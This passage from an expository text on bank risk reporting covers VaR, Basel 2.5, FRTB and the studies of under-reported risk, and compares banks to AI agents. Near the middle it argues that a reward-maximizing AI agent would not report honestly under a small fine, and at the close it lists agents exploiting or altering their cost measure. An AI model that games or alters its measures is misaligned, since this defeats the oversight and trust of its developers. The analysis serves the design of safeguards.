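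In a 2004 draft of the paper, Cuoco and Liu find that a fine of 1% of the loss beyond the reported VaR is enough to stop even a mildly cautious bank from underreporting its 90% VaR. If a bank reports a VaR of $10 million and loses $15 million, the fine is only $50,000. They also find that the capital requirement never increases the bank's overall risk or its probability of extreme losses, unlike the fixed VaR cap that Basak and Shapiro studied.

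The rules call for a 99% VaR, and with bell-curve losses a 90% VaR is only 55% as large. A bank that reported the 90% figure would have about 25 exceptions a year. In one of Cuoco and Liu's calculations, the bank reports a VaR of 5.1% of its assets when its true 99% VaR is 9.8%. In others, the bank reports its VaR accurately, and a more cautious bank sometimes overstates it.

The result also requires a fine that is immediate and depends on the size of the loss, whereas the Basel multiplier is delayed and depends on how many losses exceed the reported VaR. Cuoco and Liu interpret the fine as damage to the bank's reputation or further action by supervisors, and say that without this threat the bank would report a VaR of zero. The bank must also know its true risk and be able to trade continuously in markets without sudden jumps, so that it can reduce its positions as losses build up.

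Cuoco and Liu's result also requires the bank to be averse to risk. Sizova's model likewise implies that less cautious banks need larger penalties, and she concludes from bank data that the Basel schedule assumes more caution than banks have. An AI agent that maximizes expected reward has no aversion to risk, so Cuoco and Liu's result does not show that a small fine would make it report honestly.

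### Too few exceptions

A correct 99% VaR has an 8% chance of no exceptions in a year, so one year without exceptions is weak evidence of a problem. Several in a row suggest that VaR is too high. In that case, the bank holds more capital than the rules intend, and its traders can argue for a less conservative model.

*Banks, Internal Models* argues, with some merit, that regulators should discourage overly conservative reports. Otherwise, regulators learn nothing from the reported figures, and prudent banks give up profitable trades that would benefit society. Under Kupiec's test, a year with no exceptions also counts as evidence against a 99% VaR.

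UBS's record shows the danger of lowering a VaR because it has had too few exceptions. UBS went eight years without an exception. A correct 99% VaR would have had about 20 in that time, and the chance of having none was about two in a billion. By the usual statistical standard, UBS's VaR was far too high, and a reviewer could have recommended lowering it at the end of 2006, just before the year with 29 exceptions.

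A long run without exceptions can mean that the model is too cautious or that markets have been calm, and a supervisor can't tell which from the count alone. The supervisor could approve a lower VaR only if the new model also performs well on data from a past crisis, so that the bank has to show the old model was too conservative under stress as well as in quiet years.

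## Stressed VaR and the capital rules that followed

In the 2007–2008 crisis, most banks' trading losses were far larger than the capital they had to hold against them. The Basel Committee responded in July 2009 with the Basel 2.5 package, which added capital charges for a repeat of a past crisis, for defaults and for tranches. A larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), then replaced value at risk (VaR) in the capital formula. The new rules close many of the gaps banks had used, but they give banks new choices that affect measured risk.

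### Adding a past crisis to VaR

Stressed VaR applies the usual ten-day horizon and 99% confidence to today's positions, but uses data from a continuous 12-month period of severe stress relevant to the bank's portfolio. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) suggests 2007–2008 for many portfolios. The supervisor must approve the period.

The bank adds the two measures together:

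capital = max(VaR, m_c × average VaR) + max(stressed VaR, m_s × average stressed VaR)

The first figure in each bracket is the latest one, and the averages cover the past 60 business days. The multipliers m_c and m_s are at least 3, and too many exceptions raise both.

Suppose a bank has a ten-day VaR of $100 million and a crisis would triple it. Suppose also that the averages have caught up with the daily figures. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

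| Situation | VaR | Stressed VaR | Capital under the old rule | Capital under Basel 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Volatility halves | 50 | 300 | 150 | 1,050 |
| The bank doubles its positions | 100 | 600 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Volatility returns to its first level | 200 | 600 | 600 | 2,400 |

Under the old rule, the bank could double its positions during the calm year with no more capital than it had at the start, and its requirement then doubled when volatility returned. Under Basel 2.5, the bank needs another $1,050 million as soon as it doubles its positions, and the return of volatility raises its requirement by only 14%. A Basel Committee study, summarized by DerivSource, estimated that the package would raise average trading-book capital by two to three times, excluding trading in tranches.

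The 60-day averages also make it pointless to shrink positions for a single reporting date. But a short peak in positions adds little to the requirement. If the bank triples its positions for one day, its average VaR rises from $100 million to $103.3 million, which adds $10 million to the first part of the requirement. Banks have to calculate stressed VaR only once a week, so a position that a desk opens and closes between calculations might not affect it.

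### Trading around the crisis window

Suppose two assets had their worst years in different crises. The table shows the ten-day VaR of a $1 billion holding, in millions of dollars.

| | Recent year | Crisis A | Crisis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset X | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Asset Y | 10 | 15 | 40 |

A bank that holds $10 billion of X and uses Crisis A as its stress period needs 3 × 100 + 3 × 400 = $1,500 million of capital. If it sells X and buys Y, its requirement falls to $750 million until it changes the stress period, even though a repeat of Crisis B would now hurt it as much as a repeat of Crisis A would have hurt it before the switch. This is an inference from the formula, not a report of what banks have done.

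The FRTB narrows this opening. A bank must search all the years since 2007 for the 12 months that would be worst for its current portfolio, and repeat the search at least quarterly. But one year may not be the worst for every position. If losses on the two assets add up, a bank with $5 billion in each has a stressed VaR of $275 million in either crisis, compared with $400 million for a bank that holds only one of them. The lower figure is fair if the two crises never coincide.

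A bank could also choose positions that gained in the crisis, as safe government bonds often do. In its 2009 text, the Basel Committee asked banks to consider applying past price moves in both directions, but did not require it. A bank that did this would also test a 5% fall in a bond that rose 5% in the crisis.

*Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, provides direct evidence on the choices banks make inside ordinary VaR models. It uses the published model descriptions of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. VaR was about 50% higher when banks used more than the required one year of data, and about 10% higher when they used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios. Outside volatile periods, the less conservative choices did not lead to frequent exceptions. Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative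 choices. These are correlations among a small number of banks, so the choices may reflect other differences between them. Stressed VaR fixes the length of the data window at 12 months but leaves the simulation method to the bank.

### Defaults and tranches

Defaults barely affect a ten-day VaR. A bond with a 1% chance of default in a year has only about a 0.04% chance in ten trading days, which is too small to affect a VaR at 99% confidence. Basel 2.5 therefore added the incremental risk charge (IRC), which uses a one-year horizon and 99.9% confidence, so that a 1% annual chance of default does affect the result.

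A one-year 99.9% loss measure has the same problem further out in the tail. Taken alone, a bond with a 0.05% annual chance of default still has no measured default loss, and that probability comes from the bank's own model. A bank seeking yield per unit of capital would favor issuers whose default risk its model understates. Backtesting can't correct this, because losses should exceed the measure only about once in a thousand years.

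The Basel Committee did not trust banks' models for most securitized products, so it set charges based mainly on credit ratings. Depending on its approach to credit risk, a bank needed capital equal to 1.6% to 3.2% of a senior AAA tranche of a pool that itself contained tranches. For UBS's $50 billion of super seniors, that would have been $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, compared with write-downs of $21.7 billion. Unlike UBS's VaR, these charges would at least have grown with the position, but they relied on the same ratings that UBS had wrongly trusted.

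The Committee made an exception for tranches and related contracts on companies with actively traded debt. With permission, a bank could use a comprehensive risk measure (CRM), which had to cover every price risk, including the order in which companies default and the chance that hedges stop working. The bank also had to run stress scenarios that the Committee chose. The Committee later set a floor for the CRM charge at 8% of the standardized charge, so a bank using a model could still cut the standardized charge by up to 92%.

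### Models that are wrong in every period

Stressed VaR uses the same model as VaR on different data. If a formula halves every market move, as the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet did, it halves VaR, stressed VaR and their sum. JPMorgan's plan to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA) included lowering stressed VaR by changing the model.

A crisis window also can't capture a danger that has no precedent. At the end of 2006, UBS could have searched every past year and found no collapse in AAA mortgage tranches. For a new product, a bank has to substitute the price history of something similar. Its supervisor must be satisfied that the substitute has a good record, but a record from quiet years would have looked good for super seniors too.

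Basel 2.5 tightened the standards for models. A bank that uses a risk factor (a market price or rate that affects a position's value) in pricing but leaves it out of VaR must justify the omission to its supervisor. The standards also require trading limits to relate to the risk model consistently over time. If JPMorgan had followed this rule for its internal VaR, it would have had to convert its $95 million limit when the model changed. But backtesting covers only ordinary VaR, so a bank can go indefinitely without being penalized for an error that affects only stressed VaR.

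### Expected shortfall in a crisis

Finadium explains that the 2009 package fixed the most urgent problems and left structural flaws for a later review. The Basel Committee published the resulting rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and revised them in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). The FRTB replaces the sum of VaR and stressed VaR with a single 97.5% expected shortfall (ES), calculated for a period of stress.

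If losses follow a bell curve, 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33, so the new statistic matters only when extreme losses are more common than that. It does respond to the earlier option trade that halved VaR, because 97.5% ES rises from $13.2 million to $14.6 million. But suppose the bank sells two of the outer puts instead of three:

| | Before the trade | After the trade |
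|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $10 million | $5 million |
| 97.5% ES | $13.2 million | $11.4 million |
| 99% ES | $18 million | $21 million |
| Worst loss | $20 million | $25 million |

The trade increases the worst loss but lowers the regulatory number, because the wider tail also includes moderately bad outcomes, which the trade improves. At fair prices the trade costs the bank $70,000, so it pays only if the capital saved is worth more than that.

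Many risk factors have no price history reaching back to the crisis. The bank can therefore calculate stressed ES from a smaller set of factors and scale it up:

ES = ES(smaller set, crisis) × ES(all factors, now) ÷ ES(smaller set, now)

The ratio of current ES on all factors to current ES on the smaller set may not go below 1, and the smaller set must account for at least 75% of current ES. Suppose the smaller set gives an ES of $88 million now and $300 million in the crisis, and all the factors together give $110 million now. The result is 300 × 110/88 = $375 million. This assumes that losses from the missing factors would grow as much as losses from the others, about 3.4 times. If they would grow tenfold, and the losses add up, the correct figure is 300 + 220 = $520 million. A bank that maximized profit under this measure would look for risks that are calm now and have a short history.

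The FRTB also limits how much diversification can reduce capital. For the model-based figure, a bank calculates ES for the whole portfolio and separately for interest rates, credit spreads, equities, currencies and commodities. It then averages the portfolio ES with the sum of the separate figures. If two of these classes each have an ES of $100 million but offset each other so that their combined ES is $20 million, the charge is based on (20 + 200)/2 = $110 million. The rule would have had little effect on JPMorgan's offsetting trades in 2012, because both sides were in the credit spread class.

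### Longer horizons for positions that are hard to sell

VaR assumed the same ten-day horizon for everything. Under the FRTB, the horizon depends on the risk factor and ranges from 10 days for the share prices of large companies to 120 days for some complex credit risks. For a position with one risk factor, the rules multiply measured risk by √(h/10), where h is the horizon in days. Credit spreads have a horizon of 40 days for highly rated companies, which doubles the charge, and 60 days for riskier ones, which multiplies it by about 2.4.

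JPMorgan's credit portfolio would therefore have needed more capital. But the minimum horizon depends on the kind of asset, not on how much the bank owns. A holding of a large company's shares equal to 50 days of trading volume has the same ten-day minimum as one the bank could sell in an hour. A bank could respond by building oversized positions in assets with short minimum horizons, unless it or its supervisor chooses a longer horizon.

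### Desk approval and the attribution test

Banks used to get permission for a model covering much of their trading, but supervisors can now withdraw it from a single desk. Besides its backtests, a desk must pass the profit and loss attribution test, which checks its risk model against the bank's pricing systems. This test originally had only a pass or a fail. According to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to market risk disclosure requirements*, the 2019 version replaced this with traffic-light zones:

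| Zone | Rank correlation | Largest gap between the two distributions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | The desk uses its model |
| Amber | Between the other zones | Between the other zones | The desk uses its model and pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 | The desk uses the standardized formula |

A desk is red if it fails on either number. If a model halves every market move and results follow a bell curve, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the gap between the distributions is about 0.16, so the desk fails. If the model instead understates every move by 25%, the gap is about 0.07, which is green, and the desk would have about 10 exceptions a year, within its limit of 12. The bankwide backtest would catch this smaller error only if it affected much of the bank's trading.

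How a bank divides its positions into desks can also affect the test results. Suppose that a desk's modeled positions have daily results with a standard deviation of $50 million. The bank adds positions that the model omits, with independent results and a standard deviation of $20 million. Those positions would fail the test on their own because the model explains none of their results. But the combined desk has a rank correlation of about 0.92, well within the green zone. Banks can't group positions freely, since supervisors must approve the desk structure and each desk needs a clear business strategy. Still, if two structures are both defensible, a bank short of capital has a reason to propose the one that hides its worst-modeled positions.

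A bank also chooses which desks to put forward for model approval. If it uses whichever of the model and the formula gives each desk the lower capital charge, it benefits from errors in both. JPMorgan's staff could have benefited in the same way by sorting trades between two capital charges.

### Risk factors with too few real prices

A model can look accurate because the bank has filled the gaps between rare trades with smooth estimates. To include a risk factor in ES, a bank must therefore find real prices for it from the past year, either at least 100 or at least 24 with four or more in every 90-day period. Real prices come from trades or from quotes at which a dealer has committed to trade. A factor that fails this test needs its own capital charge, based on a stress scenario at least as severe as the ES calculation.

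The requirement would have exposed products like the super seniors, which seldom traded. It also gives a bank with 23 prices an incentive to find one more. If a factor needs $50 million of capital under its own scenario but adds only $20 million to ES, the 24th price reduces required capital by $30 million. The bank could make an extra trade, buy data from a vendor, or define the factor more broadly so that trades in similar contracts count. Buying data may improve the model. But a price shows only that somebody traded at it, and a bank selling a very large position might get much less.

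### The floor at 72.5%

Under the international standard, the standardized calculation also sets a minimum for banks that use models. Their risk-weighted assets are

RWA = max(RWA using models, 0.725 × RWA using standardized formulas)

If the standardized figure is $1,000 billion, the bank can't report less than $725 billion, however low its own models' estimate is. This gives a bound like the one for AI agents whose cost measure has a limited error. A bank with enough capital to meet a requirement of B can have a standardized requirement of at most B/0.725, or about 1.38B. So if no position's true risk is more than κ times its standardized charge, the total true risk is at most 1.38κB, regardless of the bank's models.

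It does depend on κ. Once the floor applies, lowering a model's estimate no longer reduces the capital requirement, and the bank gains by finding positions whose risk the standardized formula underestimates.

The floor also applies to the bank's total RWA, so it may not constrain a bad trading model at a bank with large loans. Suppose that loans have RWA of $700 billion under models and $800 billion under the standardized formulas, while trading has $60 billion under models and $200 billion under the formulas. The total under models is $760 billion, which is above the floor of $725 billion. The floor therefore has no effect, even though the trading model's figure is only 30% of the standardized figure.

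### Accurate models against crude formulas

The industry objects that crude measures require the same capital for safe and risky assets, so banks drop safe business and keep the riskiest assets in each category. U.S. insurers' bond purchases showed the same effect. A formula may also fail to recognize a good hedge, so that a bank can lower its capital requirement by removing it. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, argues that revised U.S. rules would bring banks back to the mortgage market after they had pulled away from it. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, warns that an earlier U.S. plan with much higher capital requirements would have pushed lending and market-making toward unregulated private credit funds, where bank capital rules do not apply.

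In a hypothetical example that illustrates both sides of the argument, a bank has a budget of 80, and each unit of an asset earns a reward equal to its true cost.

| | Safe loan | Risky bond | Opaque tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and true cost | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Standardized charge | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Charge in a faulty model | 4 | 16 | 1 |

An accurate model would charge the true cost of each asset. The bank's choices then lead to these totals:

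| Measure | Most profitable choice | Total true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Any mix that fills the budget | 80 |
| Standardized formula | 10 risky bonds or tranches | 160 |
| Faulty model | 80 tranches | 1,280 |
| Faulty model with a 72.5% floor | 13.8 tranches | 221 |

The industry is right that the accurate model beats the formula. When the model is accurate, the floor does some harm, because it cuts the safe loans the bank can make from 20 to 13.8 and still allows the usual 5 risky bonds. But when the model is faulty, the floor reduces the true cost by more than four fifths.

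A floor mostly penalizes safe business if the supervisor can tell an accurate model from a faulty one. But the tests above can all miss errors that a bank has a reason to keep, and a supervisor that can't identify faulty models needs a limit on the damage they can do. Mariathasan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Blum (2008), who found that an additional leverage requirement can help induce banks to report honestly. This is probably because a risky bank gains less by posing as a safe one when even safe banks must meet the minimum.

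When all banks use the same formula, they all overlook the risks it leaves out. The industry can fairly cite this in favor of internal models, but their advantage may be shrinking, since Mariathasan and colleagues find that banks' modeling choices have been converging.

### The rules in late 2026

In the European Union, the FRTB is due to apply from January 1, 2027. The European Commission has used its last power to postpone it, according to the Council of the EU. On June 4, 2026, the Commission adopted temporary changes, including a multiplier that it says is meant to offset the capital impact on banks that the new rules would hurt. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations* (2026) reports that the changes would run until the end of 2029. In August, the European Banking Authority (2026) noted that the European Parliament and the Council were still examining them.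 A multiplier that shrinks the whole requirement would not remove the incentive to prefer positions whose risk is under-measured, because it lowers every charge in the same proportion.

**United Kingdom.** The Prudential Regulation Authority issued its final rules, *PS1/26*, in January 2026. According to HM Treasury, the finance ministry, most of them take effect on January 1, 2027, and those for internal models of market risk on January 1, 2028. Banks may keep their existing models until then. MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026) summarizes further adjustments the regulator proposed in June, including extending the monitoring period for the attribution test from one year to three and changing the treatment of activity with little trading data.

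The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) announced a joint proposal by the three U.S. federal banking agencies on March 19, 2026. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the proposal would replace the VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall and add a standardized approach as "a credible fallback". Gayed, citing the Federal Reserve's meeting notice, reports that its board will vote on final rules on December 10, 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, large U.S. trading banks calculate capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

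## How widespread under-reporting is among banks

UBS and JPMorgan drew attention because they lost billions, so their cases can't show how often banks report too little risk. Researchers have compared many banks' reported risk with later losses, or with what other banks report for the same loan. In calm years, large banks usually reported a value at risk (VaR) that was too high. The signs of under-reporting come mainly from crises and from banks short of capital. For loans, where checks on the models are weaker, the evidence of under-reporting is more persistent.

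### Exceptions after a fall in equity

Begley and colleagues collected the 99% VaR figures and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 bank-quarters. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days.

That target is the same for every bank, however much risk it takes. Suppose a bank doubles its positions and its true VaR rises from $10 million to $20 million. If it reports $20 million, it should still have 0.63 exceptions per quarter. If it reports $16 million and losses follow a bell curve, it should have about two. The number of exceptions therefore measures the gap between true and reported risk.

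The researchers compared each bank with its own average over the period and with the other banks in the same quarter. They measured capital as the plain ratio of equity to assets, because a low VaR automatically improves a bank's regulatory ratio. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with a sample mean of 0.54. One standard deviation is a large change, equivalent to a fall in equity from 6% of assets to about 3.7%.

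The researchers roughly estimate that a bank with that much less equity reports a VaR about 20% too low. The sample banks' capital charges based on VaR averaged $1.67 billion in 2008, so a 20% reduction would have been about $330 million for a typical bank.

The link between lower equity and more exceptions was stronger where under-reporting would have been more valuable because a lack of capital should cost a bank more profit. It was more than twice as strong as the overall result at banks with large trading books, and almost twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5% in a quarter, when selling new shares is harder. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

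Begley and colleagues also found that a bank's VaR, which normally rises after volatile markets, rose less at banks with little equity. Those banks may have under-reported risk by choosing lower volatility figures for their models, though this result is statistically weaker than the others.

### Banks just past the yellow boundary

A bank with four exceptions in a year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would put it in the yellow zone. Once a bank expects to be in that zone anyway, it has less to lose from another exception.

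The test for this grouped banks by their number of exceptions over three quarters and compared how many they had in the fourth. Banks past the boundary, with four to seven exceptions, averaged 2.48 in the next quarter, almost five times the 0.50 average for banks with two or three. Among the banks past the boundary, those with low equity also had a larger increase in exceptions.

However, an honest bank with a bad model could produce much of this gap. If its VaR is always 20% too low, it will have about six exceptions in three quarters and two more in the fourth. A bank with a correct model will have about two in the first three quarters and 0.63 in the fourth. The first bank therefore has about three times as many exceptions in both periods, even though neither bank's incentives have changed.

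Begley and colleagues reply that model quality should change gradually with the number of past exceptions, while incentives change abruptly at the boundary. When they repeated the test with false boundaries elsewhere, they found nothing meaningful. This defense is reasonable, but only 24 of the 445 bank-quarters in the test were past the boundary and still in the yellow range, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from a steady rise.

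### Legal choices inside the model

A bank can lower its VaR without breaking any rule by choosing among permitted methods. Mariathasan and colleagues studied how the simulation method, the length of the data window, and the method of calculating a ten-day VaR affected exceptions at 17 banks. The table shows the more conservative option for each.

| Conservative choice | Reported VaR | Exceptions |
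|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation, alone or with other methods | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR instead of calculating a ten-day VaR directly | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| More than the required year of data | 50% higher | 38% more |

Monte Carlo simulation can include scenarios worse than anything in the bank's data. To scale a one-day VaR to ten days, a bank multiplies it by the square root of ten, so $10 million becomes $31.6 million. The researchers estimate that a bank calculating the ten-day figure directly would report about $28 million. The direct calculation has to assume that the bank's positions stay the same for ten days, which is unrealistic for an active trading desk.

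A longer data window raised VaR on average, but banks that used one had more exceptions. The difference came mainly from the crisis, when years of calm data made their VaR slow to rise. Without 2008 and 2009, it was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Banks with little equity made the conservative choices less often, and avoiding them seldom led to a penalty. The banks averaged 0.35 exceptions per quarter, compared with the about 1.25 needed to leave the green zone. In the forthcoming journal version of their paper, Mariathasan and colleagues add that banks with less conservative simulation methods had higher actual market risk but reported less of it. If so, safer positions alone do not explain the lower reported risk.

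The three estimates are not equally reliable. Banks seldom changed their simulation method, so the 10% figure is based on only a few switches and is barely significant even by a lenient test. Only one bank changed the length of its data window, so the 50% figure comes from comparing different banks, which may differ in other ways that affect VaR. The researchers also inferred the holding period from whether a bank published a one-day or a ten-day figure.

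Supervision seems to narrow the gap between banks with little equity and other banks. Their choices were more alike in countries with more supervisors per bank. Where a change of model needed approval, banks with little equity were no more likely than others to adopt a looser model, though they were 12% to 14% less likely to adopt a tighter one.

### U.S. banks after the 2013 rule

In January 2013, the Federal Reserve began to enforce a rule that was meant to capture trading risk better and required more detailed reports. In a 2022 draft of her paper, Sizova found that, compared with foreign banks, the six U.S. banks in her sample reported about 35% less risk after the rule and had 1.5 times as many exceptions. If the rule had worked, U.S. banks should have reported more risk and had fewer exceptions.

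A lower VaR alone could mean that the banks had cut their positions, but the rise in exceptions suggests that reported risk fell by more than true risk. But the result does not show that their VaR was too low. Her whole sample averaged only about 0.2 exceptions per quarter from 2011 to 2019. One and a half times that is about 0.3, less than half of the 0.63 that a correct model would produce. The U.S. banks may have gone from very cautious figures to somewhat less cautious ones. The U.S. banks with the largest trading books reported less risk but had fewer exceptions than the others, which would fit a real reduction in risk.

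Sizova also counted 252 changes of risk model at 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, of which 146 lowered capital requirements. Among the 11 banks that disclosed amounts, a looser model reduced the requirement by more than $125 million in an average quarter, and a tighter one raised it by just over $50 million. Exceptions added an average of at least $11 million to the capital banks had to hold. On these figures, a bank could lower its requirement by changing its model far more than backtesting was likely to raise it. But a change that lowers the requirement can also correct a model that was too conservative, and many of these models probably were.

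Some of Sizova's other results are fragile. Her finding on how banks respond to exceptions is weak evidence because it reversed between drafts. In 2021, she reported that each exception in the past year made a bank about 3 percentage points more likely to switch to a tighter model. In the 2022 draft, which used a larger set of model changes and a different statistical method, each exception made a bank 4 points less likely to switch.

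### Different estimates for the same loan

Syndicated loans provide a second test. Under rules that took effect after 2004, large banks could calculate the capital required for a loan from their own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. Banks in a loan syndicate lend to the same company on shared terms, so their estimates should be about the same.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential reports to U.S. regulators from 15 banks, covering 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's risk estimate for a loan with the median of all the banks' estimates for that loan in the same quarter. If three banks report 1.0%, 1.5% and 1.8%, the first is half a percentage point below the median. Comparing estimates for the same loan removes differences in the risk that banks take, much as counting exceptions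 does for VaR.

On average, the most optimistic bank's estimates were 25% below the median, and the most pessimistic bank's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities, by 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less in their main regulatory capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between low- and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point.

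Small differences in these estimates affect how much capital a bank needs. For a typical loan in the sample, lowering the probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces risk-weighted assets (RWA) from 90% to 75% of the loan. At a required capital ratio of 8%, the bank then needs $6 million of capital for a $100 million loan instead of $7.2 million.

The researchers considered several innocent explanations:

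- **Different attitudes to risk.** Banks with little capital may simply be less cautious. But the pattern also appears when the same bank's capital rises and falls over time.
- **Poor skill.** An incompetent bank should make errors in both directions, and these errors were mostly downward at banks with little capital.
- **Selective lending.** A bank may join only the loans it is optimistic about. But the pattern was at least as strong among banks that arranged the loans, which also had fees and a customer relationship to gain.
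- **Reverse causation.** Low estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so on their own they would produce the opposite correlation.

The gap was also wider for large loans, risky loans, and loans to privately owned borrowers, about which outsiders know less. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained the interest rates those banks charged less well. Plosser and Santos conclude that these estimates left out information the banks had used to set the rates. Their 2018 published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, reports the same pattern.

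Other research on shared loans suggests that incentives explain only part of the disagreement. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks found that their estimates of default differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces differences between lenders to their credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

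The comparison also can't show which bank is right. Loans had an average of only 2.4 reporting banks, so the median was often the midpoint between two estimates. If both were too low by the same amount, neither would differ from the median.

### German loans and actual defaults

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) compare banks' risk estimates with what happened to the borrowers. When Germany introduced the new capital rules in 2007, supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank could therefore have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others still under the standard formula.

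According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, banks reported lower probabilities of default for the loans already under their own models, but those loans defaulted more often and lost more money. This held in every year until the data end in 2012. Even for loans to the same firm in the same year, the reported probabilities were lower under the banks' models, so the result does not depend on which firms were in which portfolio.

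Behn and colleagues estimate that banks' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Banks that gained more from under-reporting did more of it. The result is more troubling because supervisors had approved each model only once they felt comfortable that it was reliable.

Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer. If they had honestly misjudged the risk, they would probably have charged less. Interest rates also depend on competition and loan terms, so they don't prove what any lender believed, but they are the best evidence in these studies that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they reported.

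Loan models were too optimistic even in years when VaR models were too cautious. One likely reason is that VaR is compared with losses daily and has a set penalty, whereas Plosser and Santos note that the loan rules specified no penalty for a poor model. Defaults are also rare and slow to arrive, so supervisors need years of data to notice an error in a loan model, but they might notice one in a VaR model within months from a trading desk's exceptions.

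### VaR that was too high in calm years

Begley and colleagues found a sample mean of 0.54 exceptions, which is close to the expected 0.63 only because periods with many exceptions offset periods with few. The last column of the table shows how large an error in VaR would produce each figure if all banks made the same error and losses followed a bell curve.

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Implied error in VaR |
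|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 28% too high |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 15% too low |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 21% too high |

Earlier studies also found that banks overstated VaR. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found this at six large U.S. banks between 1998 and 2000, and Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang found it at Canadian banks.

A bank that always minimized its reported risk would have reported much less in 2005, because it could have done so and stayed in the green zone. Begley and colleagues suggest that banks in that zone err on the side of caution because entering the yellow zone brings scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A high VaR also does little harm to a bank that has more capital than it needs.

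This weakens the claim that under-reporting is universal, but it fits the view that under-reporting depends on how tight a bank's capital constraint is. It also limits what a supervisor can learn from an average. If nine banks overstate VaR by 20% and one bank short of capital understates it by half, the ten would average about 0.9 exceptions per quarter, which looks only slightly high, and almost all of them would come from one bank.

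### Honest surprise in the crisis

Most of the evidence on VaR comes from 2007 to 2009, when markets changed faster than the models did. Begley and colleagues compare banks within the same quarter, which removes the effect of any surprise that hit all banks equally. Their result also held when they left out 2007, to give banks time to correct their models, and when they accounted for each bank's recent exceptions.

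An unexpected shock that hit some banks more than others is harder to rule out. UBS's mortgage losses in 2007 reduced its equity and caused a series of exceptions, but its supervisor found no sign that risk controllers had knowingly ignored the danger. A bank like this adds to the correlation between low equity and exceptions even if it never chose to under-report. The researchers limited the influence of extreme quarters by counting at most 13 exceptions in any quarter, although UBS had 25 in one.

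Without the data from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between equity and exceptions was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the comparison that adjusts for differences between banks and between quarters. Banks may have little reason to under-report in normal times because the capital constraint rarely binds, or the crisis result may have been partly honest error. The VaR data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

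The loan studies are stronger evidence against the objection. Banks in one syndicate estimate the same borrower's risk at the same time, so a general shock can't explain why those with less capital are more optimistic. In Germany, the pattern persisted for years after the crisis began, and the interest rates suggest that the lenders expected at least some of the error. Neither result proves that banks also understated their VaR on purpose, since trading and lending have different staff, models and checks.

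Supervisors could use the same comparison to separate bad luck from under-reporting. Begley and colleagues propose judging a bank's exceptions against the average for all banks in that quarter, and making the penalty depend on how scarce capital is at the bank and across the banking system. Comparing banks with each other would miss an error they all share, because that error would also shift the average.

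### How far small samples can go

The VaR studies each cover 16 to 19 banks, largely the same ones. Mariathasan and colleagues extended the sample that Begley and colleagues had built, as did Sizova, so the three studies do not independently confirm one another. The sample also contains only very large banks that publish their exceptions, so it provides little evidence about smaller banks or those that prefer not to disclose.

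Because quarters from the same bank resemble each other, having hundreds of bank-quarters only partly makes up for having few banks. The main result on equity still passes a test that allows for this similarity. But when examined separately, only 70% of the banks (about 11 of 16) showed the expected negative relationship. By chance, 11 or more of 16 would do so roughly one time in ten.

European supervisors can reach more banks by giving them all the same hypothetical portfolios and comparing the capital that each bank's model produces. Risk.net's *Regulators demand action on rogue market risk models* reports that 13 of 49 banks in one such exercise faced remedial action, eight of them urgently. According to *Fourteen EU banks face sanctions for poor market risk models*, another exercise found 20 lenders whose capital requirements were too low, and authorities planned to act on the models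 of 14. These exercises remove differences in positions and suggest that defective models are common. They can't show why a model is defective, and an outlier may overstate risk rather than understate it. A bank also knows which portfolios the supervisor will check, so its model may perform better on them than on the bank's own positions.

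## How AI agents behave under cost budgets, and which safeguards help

Researchers have to infer a bank's true risk from later losses, but when they test an AI agent in a simulation, they can record the true cost and compare it with the measured cost. An agent can fail by exceeding its budget, by using a flaw in the measure to stay within the budget, or by altering the measure itself. A developer who only compares the measured cost with the budget will notice only the first of these failures.

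### Exceeding the budget

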